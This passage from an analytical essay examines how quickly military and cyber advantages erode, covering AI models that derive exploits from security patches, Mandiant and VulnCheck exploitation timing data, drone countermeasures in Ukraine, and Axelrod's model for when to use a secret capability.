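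Xiao and colleagues point out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox tests used one component outside the full browser, and the Windows exploits help only someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported similar results on a benchmark designed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. When given the patch and the unpatched program, Mythos Preview gained complete control of the program for 21 of 41 flaws. No other model did so for any of them under the same conditions.

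Despite that lead, others could soon do the task. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported in October on GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) that Z.ai had released in August. Using about $1,000 of computing, the model turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six recent releases before the fixes reached users. The attacks worked on the browser itself, a harder test than the one in June.

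### Timing in real attacks

Field data cover what attackers do, but the best-known figure is easy to misread. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant estimated the mean time-to-exploit at minus seven days (Kutscher, 2026), down from 63 days in 2018 (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*). The measure counts the days from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw. An attack before the patch counts as a negative number, so the mean falls below zero when the days counted before patches total more than the days counted after them.

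An attacker who uses a flaw before the patch exists cannot have learned of it from the patch, so the mean time from patch to first use mixes copying with original discovery. Suppose attackers use ten flaws, six of them 20 days before the patch and four 20 days after it. The mean is minus four days. If the attackers who work from patches become twice as fast, the mean falls to minus eight. It also falls to minus eight if nobody gets faster but attackers use seven of the ten flaws 20 days before the patch instead of six.

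Slow defenders also lower the mean. The longer a software maker takes to notice and repair a flaw, the longer the first attacker can use it before the patch. In that case, a more negative mean is a sign that advantages are lasting longer, although the headline figure seems to show the opposite.

Zero-days make up most of Mandiant's data. Of the 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 that the firm tracked in real attacks, attackers first used 97 before the patch and 41 after it. The mean time to exploit fell to five days that year, from 32 in the previous two years. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* lists the predominance of zero-days and faster use of N-days among the reasons. AI is unlikely to explain much of the later fall to minus seven days. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

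Mandiant found some copying in its investigations. At least two groups attacked a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before Microsoft released patches in July 2025, and three more began attacking it afterward.

*State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, comes closer to measuring copying. It covers 495 flaws that the company added to its list of flaws used in real attacks during the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The share of flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.9 to 23.4 per cent, so zero-days cannot explain the shorter median. A fall in the share of flaws more than a year old, from 36 per cent in 2025 to 30 per cent, partly explains it.

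Copying is most likely when attackers first use a flaw between one and 31 days after its publication. VulnCheck counted 80 such flaws in all of 2025 and 75 in the first half of 2026, nearly twice the rate. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), the web version of the same analysis, nevertheless describes early attacks as steady, at about 200 flaws. That count groups flaws by publication date and includes those that attackers used on or before that date, so it can hide a shift from original discovery towards copying. However, six months is a short period, and 45 per cent more flaws were published than in the previous six months, which gave attackers more to work from.

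VulnCheck also examined 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had used only 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same as the rate for all flaws. Garrity concluded that the effect of AI so far had been "real but modest". That is a fair conclusion about the flaws AI helped to find, but it reveals little about copying. The 1,061 are flaws for which someone publicly credited AI, and attackers don't disclose when they use AI to build exploits.

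VulnCheck's data stop in June 2026, and cases from later in the year look more like the laboratory results. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign that began on 31 August, when one operator set a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management software through two flaws disclosed four days earlier. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model and took under four hours to get from an empty workspace to their first break-in. The campaign compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries.

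In November Google's threat researchers reported finding an AI system on an attacker's server. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) describes how, without human involvement, the system watched popular web applications for security updates, compared the old and new code, wrote an exploit and launched it. These cases show that attackers now use AI to derive exploits from patches within days or hours, but not how many do.

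### Why superiority in cyberspace is fleeting

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected dozens of claims about cyber conflict and considered how AI might change each. One claim is that superiority in cyberspace is fleeting, because digital systems change quickly, their owners can rearrange them, and newcomers need little to get started.

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, expects AI to strengthen all three effects and to add two more. AI itself is changing fast, so the best country's system may be only a few innovations away from becoming obsolete. AI also spreads expertise, so a state that leads today because it employs many exceptional hackers would lose that advantage if others could obtain models of comparable skill.

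Another claim is that an advantage in cyberspace comes from using a capability rather than possessing it. A state can display a nuclear missile without weakening it, but revealing too much about a cyber weapon allows the target to block it. Lohn considers the claim somewhat overstated, since governments take account of how good an opponent's hackers are without knowing their particular tools.

Lohn's reasoning leaves open whether attackers as a group lose out. One or a few simple defensive changes can make an attack tool useless, and faster patching would shorten its life further. But if AI also lets attackers make new tools whenever they need them, losing the old ones matters less. In the earlier model, W and S would then both fall, and the average number of live advantages would depend on which fell faster.

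Lohn calls these assessments preliminary. The case for fleeting superiority also depends on properties of software that ships and aircraft do not share. Attackers can replace a cyber capability soon after defenders block it, but a navy needs much longer to replace a submarine. A rival that has worked out how a new submarine evades detection faces the same delay in building its own.

### Evidence from physical operations

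Anthropic's researchers gave their models help that a military analyst rarely has. They told the models that something had changed, provided complete copies of the program from before and after, and let the models test each guess on a working copy of the target.

Captured equipment brings a military problem closer to those conditions. A rival can take apart a Shahed drone, measure it and fly a copy. A method made up of timing and tactics leaves no object to examine, so the rival has to infer it from results, which vary for many reasons.

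Suppose a rival's air defences normally shoot down 60 per cent of incoming drones, and a new method cuts that to 40 per cent. An analyst needs results from about 50 drones to have a nine-in-ten chance of detecting this change, with a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm. If the leader uses the method on only one drone in five, the average shoot-down rate falls to just 56 per cent, and the analyst needs results from about 1,300.

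AI can reduce the number of drones needed by finding what the failures have in common, such as a radio signal present only on those occasions, if someone recorded it. But better analysis doesn't make the drones arrive sooner. AI can also find patterns that are only coincidence. If an AI system checks a thousand wrong explanations and accepts a one-in-twenty risk of error on each, about 50 will seem to fit.

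The leader can also deliberately mislead the rival. An armed force can send decoys, vary its tactics or spread a false explanation for its success, while a software maker has little room for deception because a patch has to contain the real repair. Cyber operations also allow deception, and Lohn notes that AI could carry out an attack in the style of a different attacker.

Checking an explanation takes longer too. The rival has to test it on its own equipment, in conditions it has partly guessed, and if a test fails, either the explanation or the test itself may be wrong. AI should therefore speed up reconstruction most for a rival that has a captured example or detailed recordings, and least for one that has only a run of bad results.

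But a rival does not always need a full explanation before it acts. The German controllers who switched to a running commentary did not have to know how the strips worked, only that the bomber stream as a whole still showed up on radar.

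## Countermeasures on the battlefield

Ukrainian forces found an effective way to detect Russian drones by sound and shoot them down with heavy machine guns. The Russians then flew their drones 400 metres higher, out of the guns' range. Janis Kazocins, a former national security adviser to Latvia's president, recalled the episode in The Canadian Press' *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026). Changing altitude required no new equipment. Like the German controllers of 1943, the Russians could respond without knowing how the other side's system worked, since they only had to know that guns were shooting down their drones and that guns have a limited range.

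### Why a countermeasure can be cheap

A new method usually depends on several things going right at once. The Ukrainian system worked only if a sensor picked up the drone's sound, a gun crew got the warning in time and the drone flew within range. To defeat it, Russia needed to prevent only one of these, and could choose the easiest.

Satellite-guided weapons show how large the difference in cost can be. The American Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one using Global Positioning System (GPS) signals. These signals travel 20,200 kilometres from the satellites and are extremely weak when they arrive. *Jamming JDAM*, a commentary by electronic warfare specialist Thomas Withington for the British defence think tank RUSI, puts their strength at about −127 dBm. On the dBm scale, which measures power, every ten units is a factor of ten. A Russian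 Zhitel jammer transmitting at 10 kilowatts delivers about −55 dBm from 30 kilometres away, more than ten million times the strength of the satellite signal.

The United States encrypted the military GPS signal so that its weapons could ignore false signals. Jammer crews can still drown out the real signal with a strong enough transmission, without breaking the encryption. A receiver may be able to block all signals from the jammer's direction, but the Russians can place several jammers around a target in response.

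A powerful jammer reveals its position to Ukrainian artillery and can disrupt Russia's own radios and satellite navigation. Jamming also removes only part of a JDAM bomb's accuracy. The bomb's backup system estimates its position from its own motion and can bring it within 30 metres of the target, compared with 5 metres without jamming. That may be accurate enough against a large building but not a single gun.

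Some countermeasures work against a whole class of weapons, no matter how the enemy improves them. A metal shell protects a tank equally well whether software steers the attacking drone or a pilot steers it by radio. *August in Ukraine* (Burke, 2026), an account of a visit to Kyiv and Lviv, reports experts' estimates that a modern tank could survive ten to twenty hits from small explosive drones. But such protection does little for infantry. A Ukrainian defence source told Burke that drones caused 97.8 per cent of Russian battlefield casualties.

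Countermeasures are not always cheaper than the weapons they defeat. Russia could protect a limited number of headquarters with jammers, but Ukraine has to defend cities and power stations across a large country against drones that can arrive from many directions. For years it often had to use missiles that cost far more than their targets. According to Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council (RNBO), shooting down a Shahed with an interceptor drone costs less than 4% as much as using a Western air defence missile. To make its defence affordable, Ukraine needed this new type of drone and had to produce 100,000 of them in a year.

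### Two accounts of the Excalibur shell

Excalibur is an American 155-millimetre artillery shell guided by GPS. Russian jamming made it almost useless in Ukraine, but the two best-known accounts disagree about how long this took.

Dan Patt, who co-wrote the Hudson Institute's *The Quick and the Dead*, gave the shorter figure in a statement to the US Congress in March 2024. The blog Isegoria quotes him as saying the shell had a "70% efficiency rate hitting targets" when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later the rate had fallen to 6 per cent because the Russians had adapted their jamming. Patt added that a new weapon works best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear.

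The longer figure comes from confidential Ukrainian research that the New York Times reported. Online.ua's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* summarises the story. The research covered nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells that Ukrainian crews fired near Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut between December 2022 and August 2023. The share of confirmed hits peaked at 55 per cent in January, then fell to 7 per cent in July and 6 per cent in August.

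The hit rate fell to 6 per cent in both accounts, but over six weeks in Patt's and about seven months in the Ukrainian data. Ukrainian artillery commanders recalled that the shell was very accurate when they first fired it in 2022. If Patt's six weeks began with that first use, the hit rate should have reached 6 per cent by mid-February 2023 at the latest, but in the Ukrainian data it did not fall that low until August.

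Both accounts could be right if Patt's figure describes a single stretch of the front. If the hit rate in each area fell from 70 to 6 per cent within six weeks of jammers arriving, but jammers reached different areas at different times, the average for the whole front would fall more slowly. An average of 55 per cent in January would mean that jammers protected about a quarter of the targets, and 6 per cent in August would mean that they protected nearly all of them. In that case, jammers took about six weeks to work in one area, and most of the seven months was spent getting them to the others. This is a guess, but it fits both sets of numbers.

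The Ukrainian study is the better guide to the shell's lifespan, because it covers thousands of shots in three areas and gives dates. It suggests that Excalibur remained useful for at least six months after its first use. However, its "confirmed" hits leave out any that nobody observed. The reported cost per hit also rose only about sixfold, from $300,000 to $1.9 million, when a ninefold fall in the hit rate should have raised it ninefold. The cost figures and the hit rates therefore probably come from different counts.

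Russia defeated Excalibur with an established technique, GPS jamming, by placing jammers around fixed targets such as headquarters and command centres. Ukraine and its suppliers then looked for ways around the jamming. Crews can change when and where they fire, manufacturers have released software patches for some munitions, and weapons that steer by laser or by a map of the terrain do not need GPS. The US Air Force also ordered add-on seekers that let JDAM bombs home in on jammers.

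Patt blamed Excalibur's failure partly on software that its makers could not adapt quickly. Engineers had designed the shell in the 1990s, when jamming was much less sophisticated. Military radios in Ukraine have been more manageable, since Patt said they last about three months before users have to reprogram or replace them.

### Where the six-week average comes from

The Canadian Press reported in October 2026 that, across the whole war in Ukraine, opposing forces also take an average of six weeks to develop a countermeasure to a new technology. It attributed the figure to a French parliamentary committee.

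In the summary of their July 2026 French Senate committee report, *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle*, senators Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc write that the enemy develops a countermeasure an average of six weeks after a new technology appears. They are more cautious in the body of the report, where they attribute the figure to the French armed forces staff, who put the delay "of the order of" six weeks. The senators give no data or method for the figure.

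Before the Senate study, General Marc Le Bouil, who commands French air defence, gave the same figure to members of the National Assembly on 12 November 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 17*, 2025). He did not name a source either. Patt also gives six weeks for Excalibur, which may be a coincidence. The average is best treated as a rule of thumb among French officers, who may well have good reasons for it, and not as a measurement.

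Even as a rule of thumb, it does not measure how long an advantage lasts. The staff's version covers both the spread of an innovation and the development of a countermeasure, so it mixes copying with countering. Developing a countermeasure also takes less time than fielding it across an army. Theatrum Belli's *Drones, épine dorsale des guerres contemporaines* reports on a European Parliament document that puts Ukraine's innovation cycles at three to six months, a figure that may include more of the work of getting a design into service. Even a properly measured average would hide the occasional very slow response, which may matter most to the side that is ahead.

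### Russia's jet-powered drones

The contest over Russia's long-range drones has been much slower than six weeks. Russia's standard model is the Geran, its version of the propeller-driven Shahed. During 2025, Ukraine's interception rate for long-range drones fell from 98 per cent in February to as low as 80 per cent in October, according to figures published by Unmanned Airspace. The Russians had made several improvements. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* lists antennas that resist jamming, along with cameras and modems that let operators change a drone's course in flight. Le Bouil said that the Russians had also added rear-facing cameras in response to Ukraine's interceptor drones.

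Ukraine responded mainly by building many more interceptor drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) tracked the contest week by week. Interceptors had already proved effective in combat in 2025, but began to work at scale only in 2026. They flew nearly 55 per cent more missions in March than in February, and by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 drones. Russian launches then declined. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is now losing 95% of its Shaheds to Ukrainian interception* predicted that Moscow would turn to jet-powered drones.

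Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. They were too fast for some of the interceptors Ukraine had designed to catch ordinary Shaheds. They also left mobile gun crews as little as six seconds to react, down from about a minute, according to Katola (2026) in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*.

Ukraine had 17 months of warning before the large attacks of July 2026. In February 2025, its military intelligence service said that Russia was setting up production of a jet-powered Shahed, according to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the change. Mukhina's *Credit to the Russians, they know how to scale* (2026) reports that by September new interceptors had done well in tests, but Ukraine still had to produce them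 in large numbers. Better analysis of the threat would have saved little time at that stage.

The interception rate has since recovered. Ukraine stopped about 55 per cent of the 2,730 jet drones that Russia launched in September. In late October the General Staff put the rate for the Geran-4 model at nearly 60 per cent, and at up to 80 per cent in some attacks (Murdoch, 2026, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*). It reported 77 per cent for one week in late November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). On 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, gave a rate of at least 80 per cent (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). The rate varies widely between raids, and Ukraine had already stopped 84 per cent of the jet drones in one attack on 30 September.

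By Drapatyi's account, Ukraine intercepts 95 to 100 per cent of ordinary Shaheds, so at most about 5 per cent get through. Russia's switch to jets raised that share to about 45 per cent in September, but Ukraine had cut it to 20 per cent by December, five months after the first large attacks. That reversed roughly 60 per cent of what Russia had gained by switching. The countermeasure has either just succeeded or is still incomplete, depending on how large a reduction counts as success.

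The number of jets getting through has fallen much less than the percentage has. About 300 a week got through in September. In the late November week, Vivdych reports, 255 did. Russia launched about 1,100 that week, well over 50% more than in a typical September week. Russia has made up for a falling success rate by sending more drones, and it plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and similar weapons in 2027, according to Zoria (2026), *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*.

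The recovery does not depend entirely on new technology. Drapatyi said that F-16 fighters accounted for 40 per cent of the jets that Ukraine shot down, and that the fighters were short of missiles. Supplies can change an interception rate even when neither side's technology changes. Theatrum Belli's *Guerre en Ukraine 2025-2026* reports that Ukraine's success rate against missiles fell to 36 per cent in January 2026, from a historical average of 60 per cent, because its Patriot batteries were running out of ammunition. After new deliveries, the rate reached 89 per cent in some weeks of March. Measuring adaptation by interception rates therefore requires allowing for changes in supply.

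Copying can take longer still. Russia began launching Shaheds at Ukraine in September 2022, almost three and a half years before the American copy, LUCAS, was first used in combat. The United States was not under nightly attack, so it had less reason to hurry. A country at war could probably copy a simple drone much faster.

### What AI contributed

AI can affect this contest as part of a weapon, where it steers a drone or picks out a target, or by helping engineers and analysts design the next weapon or countermeasure. Most of the evidence from Ukraine concerns AI inside weapons, but whether AI speeds up the leader's search as much as the rival's response depends more on how much it helps designers.

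AI has clearly contributed to two new uses. One is software that guides a strike drone over the last stretch to its target after jamming cuts off the pilot. The other is faster targeting. *The Rise Of Machine-Speed Adaptive Hyperwar In Ukraine's Drone Campaign* (Kasapoğlu, 2026), a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes how Ukraine's networks combine drones, sensors, software and human commanders to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it. Le Gleut and colleagues similarly regard faster decisions as AI's main contribution to military operations.

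AI has also helped with countermeasures. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a module that automatically guides interceptor drones towards Shaheds. It tracks the target through the interceptor's thermal camera while the pilot chooses how to approach. Le Bouil wanted AI to help French air defence distinguish drones from slow aircraft, helicopters and birds by their radar, visual and sound signals. AI could also speed up software updates for radios and guided shells, although Patt's figures for radios do not show whether it has.

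Some of these examples are both innovations and responses. Terminal guidance was a new way to attack and also a countermeasure to jamming. Interceptors now use much the same technique to help them hit Shaheds. Both attackers and defenders have therefore gained from software that can follow an object in a camera image, and it is hard to say which gained more.

Many of the best-known adaptations in this war did not need AI. The Russians flew drones higher, placed jammers around headquarters and put jet engines on Shaheds. Drone makers connected some drones to their pilots with several kilometres of optical fibre, which jammers cannot affect. The war's fast pace also has an explanation that does not involve AI. Ukraine uses up to 15,000 drones a day, according to Le Gleut and colleagues, and produced about 4.5 million in 2025. An army that uses up drones this quickly can bring in a new design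 with the next delivery, instead of recalling old ones for a refit. Manufacturers also hear from the front constantly. A Latvian company told The Canadian Press that it received weekly information through a partner in Kyiv that works with more than 100 combat units. Soldiers modify drones themselves, with their own code and 3D printers.

No published study separates AI's effect on new uses in Ukraine from its effect on responses to them. The six-week figures are at most weak evidence that AI has not greatly shortened responses. Patt gave the figure for a weapon that Ukraine first fired in 2022, and French officers were still giving it for drones in 2025 and 2026, though AI had improved enormously by then. But the estimates are rough and cover different things, and the French officers may have repeated an old number.

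A useful study would record when each side first used a new method, when the other side noticed it, and when that other side's response reached a given share of its forces. It would also record which design teams used AI. Both armies probably hold much of this information, but they have good reasons not to publish it.

### Hiding and finding

AI may help one side hide more than it helps the other side find it. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, examines this contest and those between quantity and quality, centralised and decentralised command, and attack and defence in cyberspace. Burdette and colleagues advise the US military to look for ways to use AI for deception, mass, cyber resilience and mission command, in which subordinates decide how to carry out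 their orders.

Edward Geist, who co-wrote the report, and Marjory Blumenthal had argued in RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) that technologies of misdirection were winning, even though American planners had hoped for decades that technology would let commanders see everything on the battlefield. They argued that deception could prove to be AI's "killer app" and imagined "fog of war machines" that would use AI to confuse an enemy.

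A simple calculation shows why deception might win. Suppose an army hides 20 missile launchers among 180 decoys, and the enemy's AI correctly identifies 90 per cent of each. It will select 18 launchers and 18 decoys, so half of the enemy's strikes will hit real launchers. If the army puts out 1,800 decoys, the same AI will select 18 launchers and 180 decoys, and only one strike in eleven will hit a launcher. To get back to one in two, the AI would have to recognise 99 per cent of the decoys, which means eliminating nine-tenths of its remaining errors, while the army only has to buy more decoys. AI could also make the army's task easier by designing more convincing decoys and making them move and transmit like real units.

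An AI detector trained on pictures of an enemy's vehicles may also fail when the enemy changes how they look. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how China's army prepares to exploit this. Its troops learn to alter how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed an opponent's systems false data and overwhelm them with noise. An army may be able to do much of this without AI as good as its opponent's.

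The side searching for launchers can counter decoys by combining different sensors. A decoy that looks right to a camera may give off too little heat or reflect radar in the wrong way. If two independent sensors each expose 90 per cent of decoys, together they expose 99 per cent. The enemy then has to build decoys that fool both, which costs more. But requiring both sensors to identify a target as real also means missing more real launchers. If each sensor recognises 90 per cent of them, both will recognise only 81 per cent.

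On the front line in Ukraine, finding forces is easier than hiding them. Le Gleut and colleagues describe a zone about 20 kilometres wide in which either side can very quickly strike almost anything it sees moving. Thousands of drones watch the area constantly, and a commander who suspects a decoy can send another cheap drone for a closer look. Deception has more potential where a closer look is expensive or dangerous, such as far behind the front. It also works when the defender has only moments to decide. Russia includes decoys in its long-range drone attacks, and Ukrainian crews may have to use up interceptors on them.

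If AI helps deception more than detection, equally good AI on both sides will favour whichever side has more to hide. An armed force that depends on finding and striking targets quickly would lose much of its advantage once its rival learned to fool its sensors. But the leader can also use AI to plant false clues for a rival that is trying to work out the leader's new method. Deception could therefore shorten advantages that depend on finding the enemy and prolong those that depend on confusing it.

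## Secrecy, rediscovery and when to use a hidden advantage

A leader can delay its rival's response by keeping a new method secret. Even without spies or leaks, the rival may work out the method from its results once the leader uses it, or discover it independently while the leader holds it back. Several countries discovered radar-reflecting foil independently before anyone dropped it over Germany. AI could make both working out a method from its results and discovering it independently more likely. The leader has reason to save a secret method for an important occasion because using it may expose it, but shouldn't wait too long because the rival may discover it anyway.

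### How often others find the same flaw

Software provides the best figures on rediscovery because maintainers notice when two strangers report the same flaw. The usual pre-AI baseline is RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, which covers more than 200 zero-day exploits. On average, a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years after its discovery. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of a given stockpile within a year.

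Rediscovery looked even rarer in web browsers. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, cite a finding that researchers independently rediscovered 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in Chrome and Firefox over three years. On either figure, an agency that kept a flaw unused for a year could be fairly confident that it would still be secret.

In the spring of 2026, however, open-source maintainers began to describe getting repeated reports of the same flaws, in a mailing-list discussion titled *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Open-source projects often keep a newly reported flaw under embargo while they prepare a fix, which works only if nobody else finds it first. One contributor, Jacob Bachmeyer, argued that maintainers should treat any flaw found by an LLM as already public, since the model would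 give a similar answer to anyone who asked a similar question. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the Linux company Red Hat, replied that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period. Greg KH (2026), a maintainer of the Linux kernel, was seeing duplicates within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs had been reported more than once.

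It makes sense that similar models find similar flaws. Companies train them on much of the same public code and the same write-ups of past flaws, so they learn the same warning signs. Their users then point them at the same popular programs with much the same instructions. Some of the overlap also comes from the flaws themselves, because a real flaw is there for everyone to find and some are easy to spot. Bagnall thought that Samba's invalid reports were all invalid in different ways. If similarities among the models explained all the overlap, the models should have shared false alarms too.

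The difference between Samba's third and RAND's 5.7 per cent doesn't show that rediscovery has become six times as common. Bagnall was giving an impression, without a count or a time period, of flaws that people had chosen to report, whereas RAND measured how often outsiders disclosed flaws that a private group was keeping secret.

Bug reports are a biased sample of what a government might keep secret. The people who send them often use public models on well-known programs, so they are likely to find the easiest flaws. Suppose a program has 20 easy flaws and 80 hard ones, and any searcher has an 80 per cent chance of finding each easy flaw and a 5 per cent chance of finding each hard one. One searcher will find about 16 easy flaws and 4 hard ones. A second, equally good searcher will find about 13 of those 20, an overlap of 65 per cent. But the second searcher has only a 5 per cent chance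 of finding any particular hard flaw that the first one found.

A leader that can tell which of its secrets are hard to find can therefore expect to keep those much longer than average. To identify them, it could run every model it can obtain on the same program many times and treat as secret only what those models miss. A better model next year, or a rival's model that the leader has never seen, might still find what they missed.

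The reports also omit evidence that would make rediscovery look more common. A spy agency or criminal group that finds a flaw does not tell the maintainers, so its discovery never appears as a duplicate. Once a project has fixed a flaw, people stop finding it, so Samba's rediscovery rate of one third covers only the time that each flaw stayed open. If a third of flaws were rediscovered every three months, and all were equally easy to find, only about a fifth would stay secret for a year.

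### A rule for using a secret

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979) modeled the choice between using a secret and saving it mathematically. A broken code, a double agent or a new weapon can surprise an enemy, but using it may reveal it. Axelrod illustrated the problem with a dice game in which waiting costs money. The best policy was to act on any roll of three or more, which earned an average of $8.25. On average, acting on the first roll regardless of the number earned $7, and waiting for a six lost $3.

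Axelrod and Iliev later applied the idea to cyber conflict. In their model, a government knows how much is at stake this year, but for future years it knows only the odds. Three other numbers matter:

- Persistence (P) is the probability that a secret will still work next year if its owner does not use it this year. Rediscovery lowers P.
- Stealth (Q) is the probability that it will still work next year if its owner does use it. Reconstruction from observed use lowers Q. Axelrod and Iliev write stealth as S, but S already stands for the leader's search time.
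- The discount factor (w) is the value today of a gain of 1 next year. They suggest 0.9.

Let V be the value of the secret at the start of a year, before its owner knows that year's stakes. If the owner uses the secret when the stakes are s, it gains s now and has a probability Q of still holding something worth V next year. The total is s + wQV. If it waits, it gains nothing now but has the higher probability P of keeping the secret, which is worth wPV. Using the secret is the better choice when s + wQV is at least wPV, or:

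s ≥ w(P − Q)V

The right-hand side is the future value that the owner puts at risk by using the secret.

Suppose the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, w is 0.9, P is 0.9 and Q is 0.5. V depends on the owner's policy, so each policy has to be tried. If the owner acts on a three or more, it acts in four years out of six and gains 4.5 on average when it does, or 3 a year overall. Adding the future value of the secret if it survives gives V = 3 + (4/6)(0.9)(0.5)V + (2/6)(0.9)(0.9)V, or V = 3 + 0.57V, so V is about 7.0. No other policy does better. Acting every year gives 6.4, and waiting for a six gives 4.0. This agrees with the rule, since w(P − Q)V is 0.9 × 0.4 × 7.0, or about 2.5, which makes three the lowest roll worth acting on.

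| Persistence (P) | Stealth (Q) | Use when the stakes reach | Value of the secret (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 3 | 7.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 (always) | 6.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 4.0 |

The owner uses a secret sooner when rediscovery is more likely, because there is less to gain by saving it, but waits longer when exposure is more likely, because the owner expects to lose more from each use. Both risks reduce the secret's value. If AI makes both sides better at finding secrets and at reconstructing them, a leader could move from the top row to the bottom one. Its secret would lose 43 per cent of its value, and the leader would use it on slightly less important occasions than before.

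In the table, exposure does far more damage than rediscovery, partly because the second row lowers persistence without changing stealth. In practice, a rival can also rediscover a secret that the leader has already used, so anything that lowers P should lower Q too. If both fall by a third, to 0.6 and 0.33, the value drops to about 5.1 instead of 6.4, and the leader should act on a two or more.

Using a die roll to set the stakes also makes important events too similar to ordinary ones. Axelrod and Iliev note that in international affairs the biggest events matter far more than typical ones, and suggest stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead. With P at 0.9 and Q at 0.5, the owner should then wait for a 16 or a 32, which come up one year in three. With P at 0.6 and Q at 0.33, it should act on a 4 or more, which comes up two years in three, so a leader that would have saved its secret for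 a serious crisis would now use it in a minor one.

The effect is stronger when crises are far apart. Axelrod noted in 1979 that if the risk to a secret builds up over the years, the risk between one event and the next will be larger in peacetime, when events are rare. A secret with an annual persistence of 0.9 has a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years unused. If the annual persistence is 0.6, that chance falls to 0.6 per cent. A country at peace would then have a reason to use the secret for something smaller, such as influencing which weapons the other side buys.

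Axelrod and Iliev expected the growing trade in zero-day exploits to draw more people into searching for them. Exploits would then be rediscovered more often, so an unused one would be less likely to keep working and its holder would use it sooner. The price of each exploit would also fall. AI may be having much the same effect now. With AI, a leader that can quickly replace a lost secret can also use its secrets more freely, which is a reason for early use that their model leaves out. That gives its rival more to observe.

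### What the rule leaves out

Paulson and Griffin object in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* that Axelrod and Iliev never define the stakes properly. Political leaders in a polarised environment tend to consider every situation high-stakes, so a rule of waiting for high stakes may not restrain them much. The model also draws each year's stakes independently, although a crisis this year usually makes one next year more likely. And it omits the harm an attacker can suffer after discovery, such as the damage to American relations with Germany over the alleged tapping of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

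Paulson and Griffin's own model subtracts that harm. They prove that when gains and losses are constant or change at a steady rate, the owner should use a cyber weapon immediately if its expected total value is positive and otherwise never use it. This result assumes that no future occasion will be unusually valuable, so it doesn't contradict Axelrod and Iliev, who reach the same conclusion for criminals who steal credit card numbers, which are worth about the same every year.

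The earlier rule can also include harm the owner suffers if it loses the secret after using it. Suppose that harm is worth 3 points. With Q at 0.5, every use then adds an expected loss of 1.5 points. For the secret in the top row of the table, the owner should now wait for a four instead of a three, and the value falls from 7.0 to about 4.7. The prospect of embarrassment or retaliation can therefore offset some of the pressure to act early.

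Axelrod and Iliev test their model on four cases. The best known is Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It relied on four zero-day exploits, so it was unlikely to keep working for long if its makers held it back. For example, if each of four necessary flaws has an 80 per cent chance of lasting a year, the chance that all four last is only 41 per cent. The worm was also very stealthy. It damaged centrifuges in short bursts, hid the changes in speed from the control panel and avoided detection for 17 months. Low persistence, high stealth and high stakes all favoured using the worm immediately, as its makers apparently did.

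The 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco was much less stealthy. It spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Axelrod and Iliev think Iran acted hastily to show that it was not passive after Stuxnet. They think China routinely uses cyber espionage when the stakes are moderate because it relies on methods that might not last, often against poorly defended targets. These explanations are plausible but easy to produce after the event, because outsiders didn't know the stakes or the odds and could make almost any decision fit.

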